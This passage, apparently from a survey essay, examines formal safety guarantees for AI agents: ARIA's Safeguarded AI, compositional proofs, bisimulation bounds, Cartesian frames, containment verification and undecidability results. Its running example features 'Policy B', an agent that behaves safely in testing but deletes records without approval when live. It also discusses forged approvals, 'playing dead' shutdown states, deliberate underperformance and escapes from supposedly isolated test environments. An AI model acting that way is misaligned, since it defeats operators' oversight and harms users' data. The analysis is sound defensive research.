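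Nora Ammann later became programme director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised programme thesis of May 2026, confirms that the £18 million went to the toolkit and gives a second reason for the change. The original plan depended on an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", and such a consensus had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce verified software and other artefacts.

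If an AI agent writes a firewall, a proof that the firewall blocks certain traffic holds regardless of what the agent would do elsewhere. The proof therefore doesn't require a model of the agent's behaviour in other deployments, but it also doesn't show that the agent itself is safe.

Specifications do not yet include probabilistic temporal logic or counterfactual queries, but both are planned. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If disk faults alone would destroy 1.5% of records, and 2% are destroyed when the agent runs, the agent adds half a percentage point. This compares two rates, so in Pearl's terms it is a question about intervention, which a randomised experiment can answer.

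ARIA's 2024 call promised a single reference text for the language. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician outside the programme, reports that only a few of the theory teams remained in the main project and that a group around David Jaz Myers was to write about 300 pages by September 2026. The post warns that its account may contain errors. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has a more recent call for security-critical software components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the components.

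### Combining guarantees for parts

Different people will build the parts of a large system, so the parts' guarantees need to fit together. In 1985 Pnueli proposed assume–guarantee reasoning for this purpose. Engineers verify each part under an assumption about its inputs, then check that the other parts ensure the assumption holds. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) develop a general algebra for such arguments. ARIA funded their work.

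In the simplest case each part is a Moore machine. It has a state s, shows an output v(s) and moves to the state u(s, i) when it receives an input i. A certified machine comes with a condition φ on its states, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs, which satisfy

φ(s) ∧ α(i) → φ(u(s, i))
φ(s) → γ(v(s))

The first line means that a machine in a good state stays in good states as long as its inputs meet the assumption. The second line means that every output from a good state meets the guarantee.

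Suppose an approval server sends tokens to the records agent, and the agent deletes the record when it receives a token. Each machine's state is two bits, which start at 0 and stay at 1 once they change. The server outputs its two bits.

| | Approval server | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | tok: it has issued a token; app: the operators have approved | del: it has deleted the record; seen: it has received app = 1 |
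| Step | a genuine approval sets tok and app; a forged one sets only tok | an input with tok = 1 sets del; an input with app = 1 sets seen |
| Condition φ | tok → app | del → seen |
| Assumption α | nobody forges an approval | tok → app |
| Guarantee γ | tok → app | del → seen |

The server preserves its condition because, without forgeries, tok and app change together. The agent preserves its condition because, given its assumption, any input that sets del also sets seen. The server's guarantee must also imply the agent's assumption, which it does because they are the same formula. Capucci and Myers' composition rule then guarantees that, in the combined system, the agent never deletes without an approval as long as nobody forges one. A developer who replaces the agent has to recheck only the agent. But the combined system still assumes that nobody forges approvals, and somebody has to justify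 that assumption separately.

The rule also works when two machines depend on each other. Suppose the agent sends receipts back to the server, and each machine's guarantee assumes that the other's outputs are correct. This is not circular, because each output depends only on the current state, both conditions hold at the start, and each step preserves them. Liveness properties don't combine this way. If each machine guarantees only that it will eventually act provided the other does, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees. Capucci and Myers cover conditions on states and leave more general temporal properties to future work, which they expect to base on supermartingale certificates.

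Probabilistic guarantees can be combined by adding their failure probabilities. If the server issues a false token with probability at most 0.01 per session, and the agent violates its condition despite correct inputs with probability at most 0.02, the combined system fails with probability at most 0.03. This bound holds even if the two failures are related. By contrast, Capucci and Myers multiply probabilities when they run random machines side by side, which treats the machines as independent. That assumption may be wrong if both machines run on the same server.

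For differential equations, a Lyapunov function replaces φ and measures how far the system is from equilibrium. Its value must fall quickly enough unless the inputs push the system away. Each connection between parts can reduce the margin, so a long chain of certified parts may lack a guarantee as a whole.

Under another rule, a certificate for a simple model also applies to a detailed system if every step of the system corresponds to a step of the model. A certificate for the test copy would then also apply to a live system that matched it exactly.

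### Moving to a similar environment

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies what happens when two environments match only approximately. The environments are Markov decision processes with a set of "safe" states, such as shutdown, that the agent can't leave. An agent counts as safe if it eventually reaches one of these states.

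They measure how different two environments are with an approximate version of bisimulation. For a state s of one environment and a state t of the other, the distance is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [c_R |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + c_T W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a))]

where the maximum is over actions a, R₁ and R₂ give the rewards, P₁ and P₂ give the distributions over next states, and the positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the Wasserstein distance. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, where a move from s′ to t′ costs d(s′, t′) per unit. The definition refers to itself, but exactly one function satisfies it. To compare whole environments, we match every state in each with the closest state in the other and take the largest of these distances.

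The first theorem concerns agents that come close to maximising a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then there is a number δ such that, in any environment within δ of the original, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in at most N + 1 steps. The theorem requires the safe states in the new environment to be isolated, meaning that no other state is within √δ of them.

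Without isolation, the result fails through what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that the agent can leave it with a tiny probability η at each step, and they redirect every transition into shutdown to this state. The agent then never truly shuts down. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, c_T = 0.9, η = 0.001, and the state that the agent escapes to is at distance 1 from shutdown. The distance between the false shutdown and the real one is then

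(0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.01.

The distance is so small because the formula gives less weight to later differences, and the agent waits 1,000 steps on average before it escapes. But for safety, an escape after 1,000 steps may be just as bad as an immediate one. To rule out such an escape, a designer has to know which states in the new environment resemble shutdown, so knowledge of the old environment is not enough.

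The second theorem is for a fixed policy, such as a language model. States include the language model's internal representation of its input, and the theorem assumes a limit on how fast action probabilities change as this representation changes. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by at most

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

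per unit of change, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. For the four-state chain, with d as the only safe state, λ is 0.9 and the limit is 10 × 11 = 110. Moving probability η from approval to misreading lowers the chance of reaching d by 10η, and Gunter and colleagues count it as a change of size 2η. The actual rate is therefore 5, so the bound is 22 times too loose here. For slower systems it grows quickly, to 10,100 when λ is 0.99.

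The measure of change also multiplies any shift in the representations by the number of states and by the policy's maximum rate of change. Policy B waits in the test copy and deletes in the live system. If its representations of the two are almost the same, its maximum rate of change must be enormous, and the theorem correctly gives no useful guarantee. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They also expect more capable language models to represent test and live inputs more differently, which would weaken the bounds further. Their definition of safety is also narrow, since it counts an agent as safe even if it resists shutdown for a long time before complying.

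Later work has approached the problem differently. Santos-Grueiro's 2026 bound uses how much an agent can learn about where it is running, rather than how much the environments differ. ARIA's call listed bounded behavioural distance among the relations its language could support, and one of the funded theory projects is about such metrics.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

Each of these guarantees requires an adequate specification and world model, and it is doubtful that anyone can write them for an agent that browses the web or runs a business. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves argue that it is hard to formalise a task in an open-ended domain without leaving a gap between what the designer specified and what they intended, and they give this as a reason to fear advanced AI. They also concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general.

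They reply in part that a specification doesn't need to be general or unique. Engineers can define harm for one context, and can use several specifications at once or a probability distribution over specifications, learned from data. Using several helps if they have different gaps. But a learned distribution may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where a guarantee matters most.

For world models, they reply that the model can include more possibilities than necessary, but this weakens the bounds. Suppose the designer of the records agent also allows for operators who never approve, so that r can be 0. If e is above zero, the agent then eventually misreads the log with probability 1, and the best bound on the probability of a violation rises from 0.10 to 1. Limiting each session to ten steps lowers the bound to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.049. A designer can thus use cautious modelling to find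 out what to change, but in an open-ended setting the model may have to allow so many possibilities that no useful agent could pass.

ARIA's documents treat specification as ongoing work. The 2024 call envisages groups of people writing the models with AI systems and continuing to revise them. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare the model with incoming observations. A monitor can reveal that a world model is wrong, but sometimes too late. For example, if the agent misreads the log more often than the model allows, the evidence is the records it has already deleted.

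The change of direction is a partial answer because it moves the programme to systems with clearer specifications. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She leaves open how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. For models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, where the causal structure is often uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

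## What the languages assume about agents and environments

Most guarantees that an agent is safe in every deployment have the same structure, whichever logic supplies the formula φ:

for every environment e in a class 𝓔, every run of the policy π in e satisfies φ.

The claim rests on five premises:

- The same policy π runs in every deployment.
- Its inputs and outputs are fixed, so that π fits into each e.
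- The environment responds to what π does but doesn't depend on π itself.
- The words in φ, such as "harm", are true or false in the model.
- The class 𝓔 includes the environment in which the agent actually runs.

All five are questionable for an agent built on a language model.

### Whether it is still the same agent

A company may change its records agent every few weeks by retraining the underlying language model, giving the agent a memory or adding tools. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model as a function with fixed parameters. Retraining changes the parameters, so a guarantee for the old function doesn't cover the new one.

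Even a change of sampling settings can change how likely an agent is to take an action. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, uses a model's raw probabilities, which correspond to sampling at temperature 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to deleting without approval and 0.99 to waiting. At temperature 2, the sampler takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the probability of deletion to about 0.09.

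A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each history. Under this definition, a language model given new tools, a new memory or further training is strictly no longer the agent that the designer specified. A new tool adds actions that the old policy never chose. A new memory lets the agent's actions depend on events that it would previously have forgotten. Further training produces a new policy unless the retrained model would act the same way after every history. New entries in an existing memory don't produce a new agent, because the policy already covers the histories that lead to them.

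The designer can reply by proving the guarantee for a set of policies, such as every policy whose action probabilities stay within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the old agent's after every history. Over ten steps, the probability of a violation then rises by at most about one percentage point. Nobody can check this condition after every history for a large language model. A proof for every possible policy avoids the check but supports fewer claims.

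### Where the agent ends

Fixed inputs and outputs require a boundary between the agent and its environment. In Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, the modeller chooses this boundary. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and a · e is the world that results when the agent chooses a and the environment chooses e. A finite frame is a matrix with a row for each a and a column for each e.

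Suppose the records agent chooses without seeing what the operators do:

| | Operators approve | Operators don't approve |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | w₁: approved deletion | w₂: unapproved deletion |
| Wait | w₃: approved, record kept | w₄: not approved, record kept |

Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) define a set of worlds S as ensurable if

there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.

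In the matrix, this means that some row lies entirely inside S. "No unapproved deletion" is the set {w₁, w₃, w₄}, which contains the whole "wait" row, so the agent can ensure it. The agent can't ensure "The agent deletes exactly when the operators approve", because that set is {w₁, w₄} and contains neither row. If the agent sees the operators' decision first, it gains a row with the worlds w₁ and w₄, and can then ensure this set too.

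Garrabrant and colleagues describe four ways to change a frame, and each changes what the agent can ensure.

| Operation | Example | Effect on what the agent can ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Committing: remove some of the agent's options | The agent can no longer wait | It loses "no unapproved deletion" |
| Assuming: remove some of the environment's options | The operators always approve | It gains "approved deletion" |
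| Internalizing: move part of the environment into the agent | The operators and the agent act as one team | The team gains "approved deletion" without an assumption |
| Externalizing: move part of the agent into the environment | The designer separates a language model from its monitor | The language model alone loses "the record is deleted" |

For the last row, suppose that a language model can propose deleting a record and a monitor permits or refuses the deletion. Together, they can ensure a deletion. If the designer treats the monitor as part of the environment, the language model can ensure only that the record is kept, by proposing nothing. The statement "the agent can't ensure a deletion" is then true of the language model but false of the whole product. ATL formulas similarly name the coalition whose abilities they describe.

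Frames also give a test for whether something is an input. S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that produces the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S and the same world as a₁ otherwise. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the blog post that began this work, Garrabrant proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls. Suppose for some e, the option a₀ leads into S and a₁ leads outside it. If S is observable, some option a produces the same world as a₁ whenever the result is in S and the same world as a₀ otherwise. If a · e is in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so S is not observable.

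If the records agent can forge an approval in the log, "the log shows an approval" is not observable in this sense. A guarantee that treats the log as an input therefore assumes that the agent can't write to it.

In their 2019 survey *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Abram Demski raise a broader objection, that no fixed boundary fits a real agent. They contrast a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The player sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. The embedded agent has no well-defined input or output channels. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about and modify itself. The records agent's weights, for instance, are files on a disk, possibly on the server it manages. If the company runs a second copy of the agent, the two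 copies will make the same choice in the same situation, and it's unclear whether the second copy's action counts as an output of the first.

Cartesian frames partly address this objection, since a modeller can put several frames on the same set of worlds and check a claim in each. But every frame still has a sharp boundary and an agent that chooses freely, and the theory doesn't determine which frame is right for a safety claim. The frames also describe only what an agent could do, not what it will do, and the 2021 paper leaves probabilities to future work. For a deployed system, the better reply is to engineer the system so that all of the agent's effects must pass through a channel the designer can check.

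### Environments that depend on the policy

Other parties may respond to an agent's policy before the agent acts. For example, a company may deploy an agent only if it passed the tests. The modal agents of provability logic choose their actions by reasoning about another agent's program.

In Newcomb's problem, the standard example in decision theory, an agent can take one opaque box, or take it together with a second box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Garrabrant and colleagues write this as a 2×2 frame whose columns are "money in the opaque box" and "no money". The frame includes a world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the large sum, although a perfect predictor would never allow it.

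A guarantee over a whole class of environments can still apply when the environment depends on the policy. Let e_π be the environment that forms in response to policy π. If π is safe in every environment in 𝓔 and e_π is in 𝓔, then π is safe in e_π. This holds even if no other policy would face the same environment. It also holds when the environment contains a copy of the agent, as long as 𝓔 includes such environments.

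The dependence does matter when a designer compares policies or uses probabilities measured with a different policy. Suppose operators who work with the cautious policy C read every request carefully and approve half of them. If they work with policy A for a year and come to trust it, they may approve nearly everything without reading. A world model fitted to C's sessions would then be wrong about A's. The designer has to include in the model how the new policy is likely to change the operators' behaviour.

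### Whether "harm" is true or false

A formula can contain an atom called "harm" only if something determines when the atom is true. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* notes that nobody can list all harmful responses, and relies on an "oracle", which can be a larger language model or a group of human moderators, to label each response harmful or harmless. The method also assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows, which makes harmlessness a safety property. Human moderators might violate this assumption by rejecting a partial reply that gives a dangerous instruction but accepting the complete reply, which goes on to explain why nobody should follow that instruction.

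Even a precise atom can miss part of what people mean. *MAGS* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write formal rules and then produce programs that satisfy them. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, certified the programs for all 220 tasks, but only 82 of the 100 command-line programs passed a separate security check. In the other two domains, robotics and code for graphics processors, every certified program passed the independent checks because the formal rules already covered what those checks measured.

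One reply is to replace "harm" with definite events, such as an unapproved deletion. This works well for actions that pass through a known interface, but not for deception, which depends on what words mean and what the listener believes. The other reply is to include the labelling procedure in the specification. "Our moderators would label at most 1% of these responses harmful" is either true or false, even if other moderators would disagree with their labels.

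### Whether the actual environment is in the class

*Embedded Agency* points out that an agent smaller than its world can't store an exact model of that world, so the true environment isn't among its hypotheses. This undermines learning guarantees that assume it is. Designers have the same problem, because their models are also much smaller than the world. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, discuss a failure of this kind that emerged in July 2026, in which AI agents had attacked real systems from a test environment that the evaluators wrongly believed was isolated. If a model marks every step of such a test as "not live", a valid proof about that model may cover none of the damage.

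The usual reply is that a model in 𝓔, like the world models used in certificates, can include steps that are impossible in the real environment, as long as it includes every step that is possible. A designer who is unsure whether a test is isolated can add a transition from the test to the outside network, and the guarantee must then hold after that transition too. But the model can still omit a route that nobody has thought of. Kang and Kim similarly argue that proving a program can't be exploited moves the remaining risk elsewhere rather than removing it.

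### A known policy or arbitrary actions

A designer can state a guarantee for one known policy or for every policy. In a Cartesian frame, a known policy is one row, and the guarantee requires every world in that row to be safe. If the agent may follow any policy, every world in the matrix has to be safe.

*BEAVER* takes the known-policy approach. It runs the actual language model to obtain next-token probabilities and computes bounds on how likely the model's responses are to satisfy a rule. The rule must be a function that a computer can evaluate on any complete response. A typical claim would be "given this prompt, the probability that the response contains an unapproved call to delete is at most 0.001". The claim applies only to that model, prompt and sampling method.

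Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, take the other approach. They verify the ordinary software that receives the language model's requests and carries them out. In the proof, the language model is a procedure without a body that may return any value of a given type, such as delete, wait or halt. The proof has three parts:

1. The designer writes a simple model of the software and a policy for its external effects. The policy can refer to the state before a step, the requested action, the effect and the state afterwards.
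2. Dafny checks that the model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
3. Dafny also checks that the starting states match, and that each step of the real software matches a step of the model with the same request, in a way that carries the policy over.

By induction, every run of the software matches a run of the model, so the software obeys the policy too. For the records agent, the software would carry out a deletion only if the operators had set an approval bit that the language model can't change. It would turn any other deletion request into an event with no effect. Policy B would still make its early requests when live, but the software would refuse them.

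Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Language models wrote the specification, the model and the proofs, and additional checks rejected specifications that were empty or merely restated the code.

Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on an assumption they call effect exclusivity, that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. They mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. The boundary problem therefore remains, but engineers can investigate it by looking for ways the agent could act without going through the interface.

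| Claim about the records agent | Known policy | Arbitrary actions behind verified software |
|---|---|---|
| It never deletes without approval | Requires a bound on the model's behaviour | Provable from the software |
| It eventually deletes an approved record | Possible, given assumptions about the environment | Not provable, since the agent may never ask |
| It acts the same way in test and live systems | Possible in principle | Not provable, unless the software leaves no choice |
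| It doesn't deceive the operators | Possible only if a rule for deception exists | Outside the method |
| The guarantee survives further training | No | Yes |
| The guarantee survives a new tool | No | No, because the set of requests changes |

The arbitrary-actions approach suits a short list of prohibited effects, especially when the language model changes often. It does not show that the agent is useful or honest. A designer can combine the two approaches by proving that the prohibitions hold for every policy and measuring how useful the current policy is.

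### What competent behaviour reveals

A guarantee about what an agent will do, not just what its software permits, has to specify the agent's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a specification of competent behaviour can also determine what information the agent must contain.

The agents receive a goal and then choose actions. A basic goal is a temporal formula that requires a chosen set of state–action pairs to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A designer can put these goals in sequence and join sequences with "or". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For example, "First get approval, then delete the record, or else find an operator" has depth 2.

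The agent is competent up to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves ψ).

The agent can have any internal workings, but its policy must be deterministic. The environment must have finitely many fully visible states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other.

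Let P be the true probability that an action a in a state s leads to a state s′. The theorem states that for n > 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of this probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An algorithm estimates the transition probability by giving the agent goals of the form "either this or that", where the two halves require different actions. The agent's choice indicates which half is more likely to succeed, and the algorithm can narrow down the probability by varying the goals. For large n and small δ, the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n.

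In the probabilistic version of the records agent, the operators approve with probability 0.098 per step and the agent misreads the log with probability 0.002. If someone restores the record after every session, so that every state stays reachable, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error bound is 0.044 for approvals and 0.0067 for misreadings. The bound for misreadings is more than three times their probability, so the agent's policy might contain no sign that they ever happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn rare transitions, but these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

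The policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results carries no information about the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state, whatever those probabilities are. They also tested a simplified algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. This result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

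A designer who specifies agents by behaviour alone can't specify one that handles long sequences of goals well in the live system but has no accurate model of how that system usually works. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent and using it to check the agent's plans. That would help with the shortage of good world models, but the method depends on the agent doing its best on every goal, because an agent that deliberately failed some of them could yield a wrong model.

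The theorem also doesn't determine how the agent uses its information or what it wants. A planner derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and other methods infer a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and its goals. In each case, two of the three determine the third, at least approximately, but a policy alone determines neither the goal nor the world model. An agent following Policy A may wait for approval because it defers to the operators, or because it expects the database to reject unapproved deletions. If the live database accepts them, only the agent that defers to the operators would still wait.

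The theorem covers many goals in one environment, but a safety guarantee for every deployment has to cover many environments. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to enough changes in its environment, and transition probabilities don't always determine that model. Competence at many tasks in the test copy therefore doesn't show that an agent will adapt to the live system. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent shutdown and irreversible deletion, two of the events that safety specifications most often describe.

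### What each language takes as given

The languages differ in how they represent the agent and its environment, and in which alternatives they compare with the actual run.

| Language | The agent | The environment | Source of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Whatever produces the actions in a run | Whatever produces the other events in the run | None inside a formula; the model supplies the runs to check |
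| CTL | Some of the transitions in a state model | The other transitions | Branches from the current state |
| ATL | A player with a set of moves | The other players, who may do anything | The strategies of a chosen coalition |
| STIT | A chooser whose options are independent of the others' | Chance and the other agents | Other runs through the same moment |
| HyperLTL | A set of runs | The inputs recorded in those runs | Other runs in the set |
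| Lewis's conditional and YLTL | No special role, except as a party with knowledge in YLTL | No special role | The runs that a similarity relation ranks as closest |
| Structural causal models | One or more mechanisms that compute actions | The other mechanisms and a distribution over background variables | Interventions on variables |
| Provability logic | A program that acts on what it can prove | Another program with readable code | Statements that PA proves about each action |
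| PCTL | A policy with known or bounded probabilities | A Markov chain, or a set of them | Random outcomes, and the other chains in the set |
| Cartesian frames | A set of options, one of which the agent chooses freely | A set of options outside the agent's control | The other cells of the matrix |

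## Whether a guarantee over all situations can be checked

"Policy B never deletes a record without approval" is easy to state formally, as the claim that every run of B satisfies ¬del W app. The claim is false, but operators who have run B only in the test copy cannot find that out. A formal language settles whether someone can state a guarantee, but not whether the guarantee is true or whether anyone can establish it. Several recent papers argue that nobody can establish such guarantees for advanced AI, even in principle.

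### The argument from Rice's theorem

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give a standard version of the argument. It has four premises:

1. An AI system is a computer program, and the systems in question include every program that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can run.
2. Whether a system is aligned depends only on what it outputs for each input. Melo and colleagues suppose that somebody has already written a computable "judge", which accepts or rejects each pair of input and output. A system is aligned if the judge accepts all its pairs.
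3. Some programs are aligned and others are not.
4. Suppose a property depends only on the function that a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it. Then no algorithm decides correctly, for every program, whether the program has the property. Henry Rice proved this in 1953.

It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether it is aligned.

The argument is valid, and the proof for the approval rule is short. For any program M and input i, we can build a records agent N that simulates one more step of M on i at each of its own steps and otherwise waits. If the simulation ever halts, N deletes the record, whether or not anyone has approved. N therefore obeys the approval rule exactly when M never halts on i. An algorithm that could decide whether any given agent obeys the approval rule could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing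 proved impossible in 1936.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to agents that interact with an environment, by treating the agent, its task and its random numbers as one program that outputs the history of the interaction. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the second premise limits the argument, because Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states. An algorithm can decide those facts, which is useful in practice because they can guarantee facts about behaviour, as with software that carries out a deletion only if the operators have set an approval bit.

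### From all programs to one agent

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether a particular agent can be verified. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) contrasts AI systems with sorting algorithms, which people trust because they can prove that the output is always in order. Rice's theorem applies to sorting too. "Sorts every list correctly" is a property of the function a program computes, and only some programs have it, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Textbooks still prove particular sorting programs correct.

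Whether a single agent is safe is always decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. But an agent could be safe even if no proof of its safety exists in the axioms that people accept. Such agents exist for any sound set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check. If they didn't, an algorithm could search in parallel for a proof that an agent obeys the approval rule and for a run that breaks it. One search would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide the rule for every agent, which is impossible.

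One example is an agent that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and deletes the record if it finds one. The agent is safe if Peano arithmetic is consistent. In that case, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent is safe, but a stronger theory can. The example is contrived, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that useful agents resemble it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites such results as grounds for pessimism, but grants that they describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

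Gumbau Mezquita tries to strengthen the argument as it applies to agents that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update changes its status as safe or unsafe. The paper then concludes that even someone who knows the current version is safe has no algorithm for telling whether the next one will be.

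This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a safe agent must at least respond to requests, and Φ replaces every program with one that never responds. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. It leaves a program's safety status unchanged exactly when the program was already unsafe, so deciding whether the status changes is as hard as deciding safety. But anyone who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one won't be. A designer can make the good outcome predictable too, by choosing an update rule that installs a successor only with a checked proof that it obeys the approval rule.

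### Building only agents that come with a proof

Melo and colleagues propose building aligned AI from a finite set of components and operations with proofs, instead of concluding that it is impossible. Every finite combination of these then has the same guarantee. The simplest construction runs the judge on each output before releasing it and replaces a rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. It works for any model that always finishes its computation. The verified software that Moon and Varshney put around a language model does something similar for forbidden effects.

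Melo and colleagues see loops as the main obstacle. A language model always finishes computing its next token, but an agent may call it repeatedly with no fixed end. Agent N, for example, responds promptly at every step, yet the question about its whole run is still undecidable. They propose limiting the total number of steps, after which the agent must enter a final state and stay there.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes safety decidable only for one finite configuration at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. But this again rules out only a general procedure. For some agents, a proof by induction on the number of steps can cover databases of every size at once.

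A better objection is that an agent's environment is hard to specify. The input to a sorting program is a list, and "in order" has an exact definition. For an agent that works on the open internet, somebody has to define which situations count and what would be harmful in each. Even a perfect decision procedure, which Rice's theorem rules out, would still need those definitions. Developers also train language models as a whole instead of assembling them from components with proofs, so the method currently suits the software around a model better than the model itself.

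### Networks with bounded input

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, as Agarwal acknowledges. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program could in principle run the model on each. Whether the guarantee holds is therefore decidable, but there are too many inputs to check it this way in practice.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the context window holds 100,000 of them. The number of full-length inputs is

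100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000.

A computer that checked 10¹⁸ inputs per second would need about three billion years to check every seven-token input.

Verifiers use the network's structure to avoid checking every input separately. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive (the unit is "on") or output 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find any violation of a linear specification. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

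The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

- "not x" is 1 − x;
- "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1);
- "x or y" is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

Inputs can lie between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that sums x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some choice of input values makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete.

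For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the difficulty of checking a guarantee depends heavily on the length of the input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each attention step picks out exactly one position in the text. If inputs can have any length, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder than NP-complete problems are believed to be. The shortest accepted input can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer, so no realistic test would include it. If the context window is limited to n tokens, the problem is in NP, because anyone who guesses an accepted input can confirm it by running the network. The paper also shows how to translate any transformer with fixed precision into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially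 larger, so LTL can in principle describe exactly which inputs such a transformer accepts.

### How large a network can tools handle?

An annual competition shows the scale at which verification tools work. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems, including these:

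| Task | Parameters | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification by small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generation and distance prediction | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

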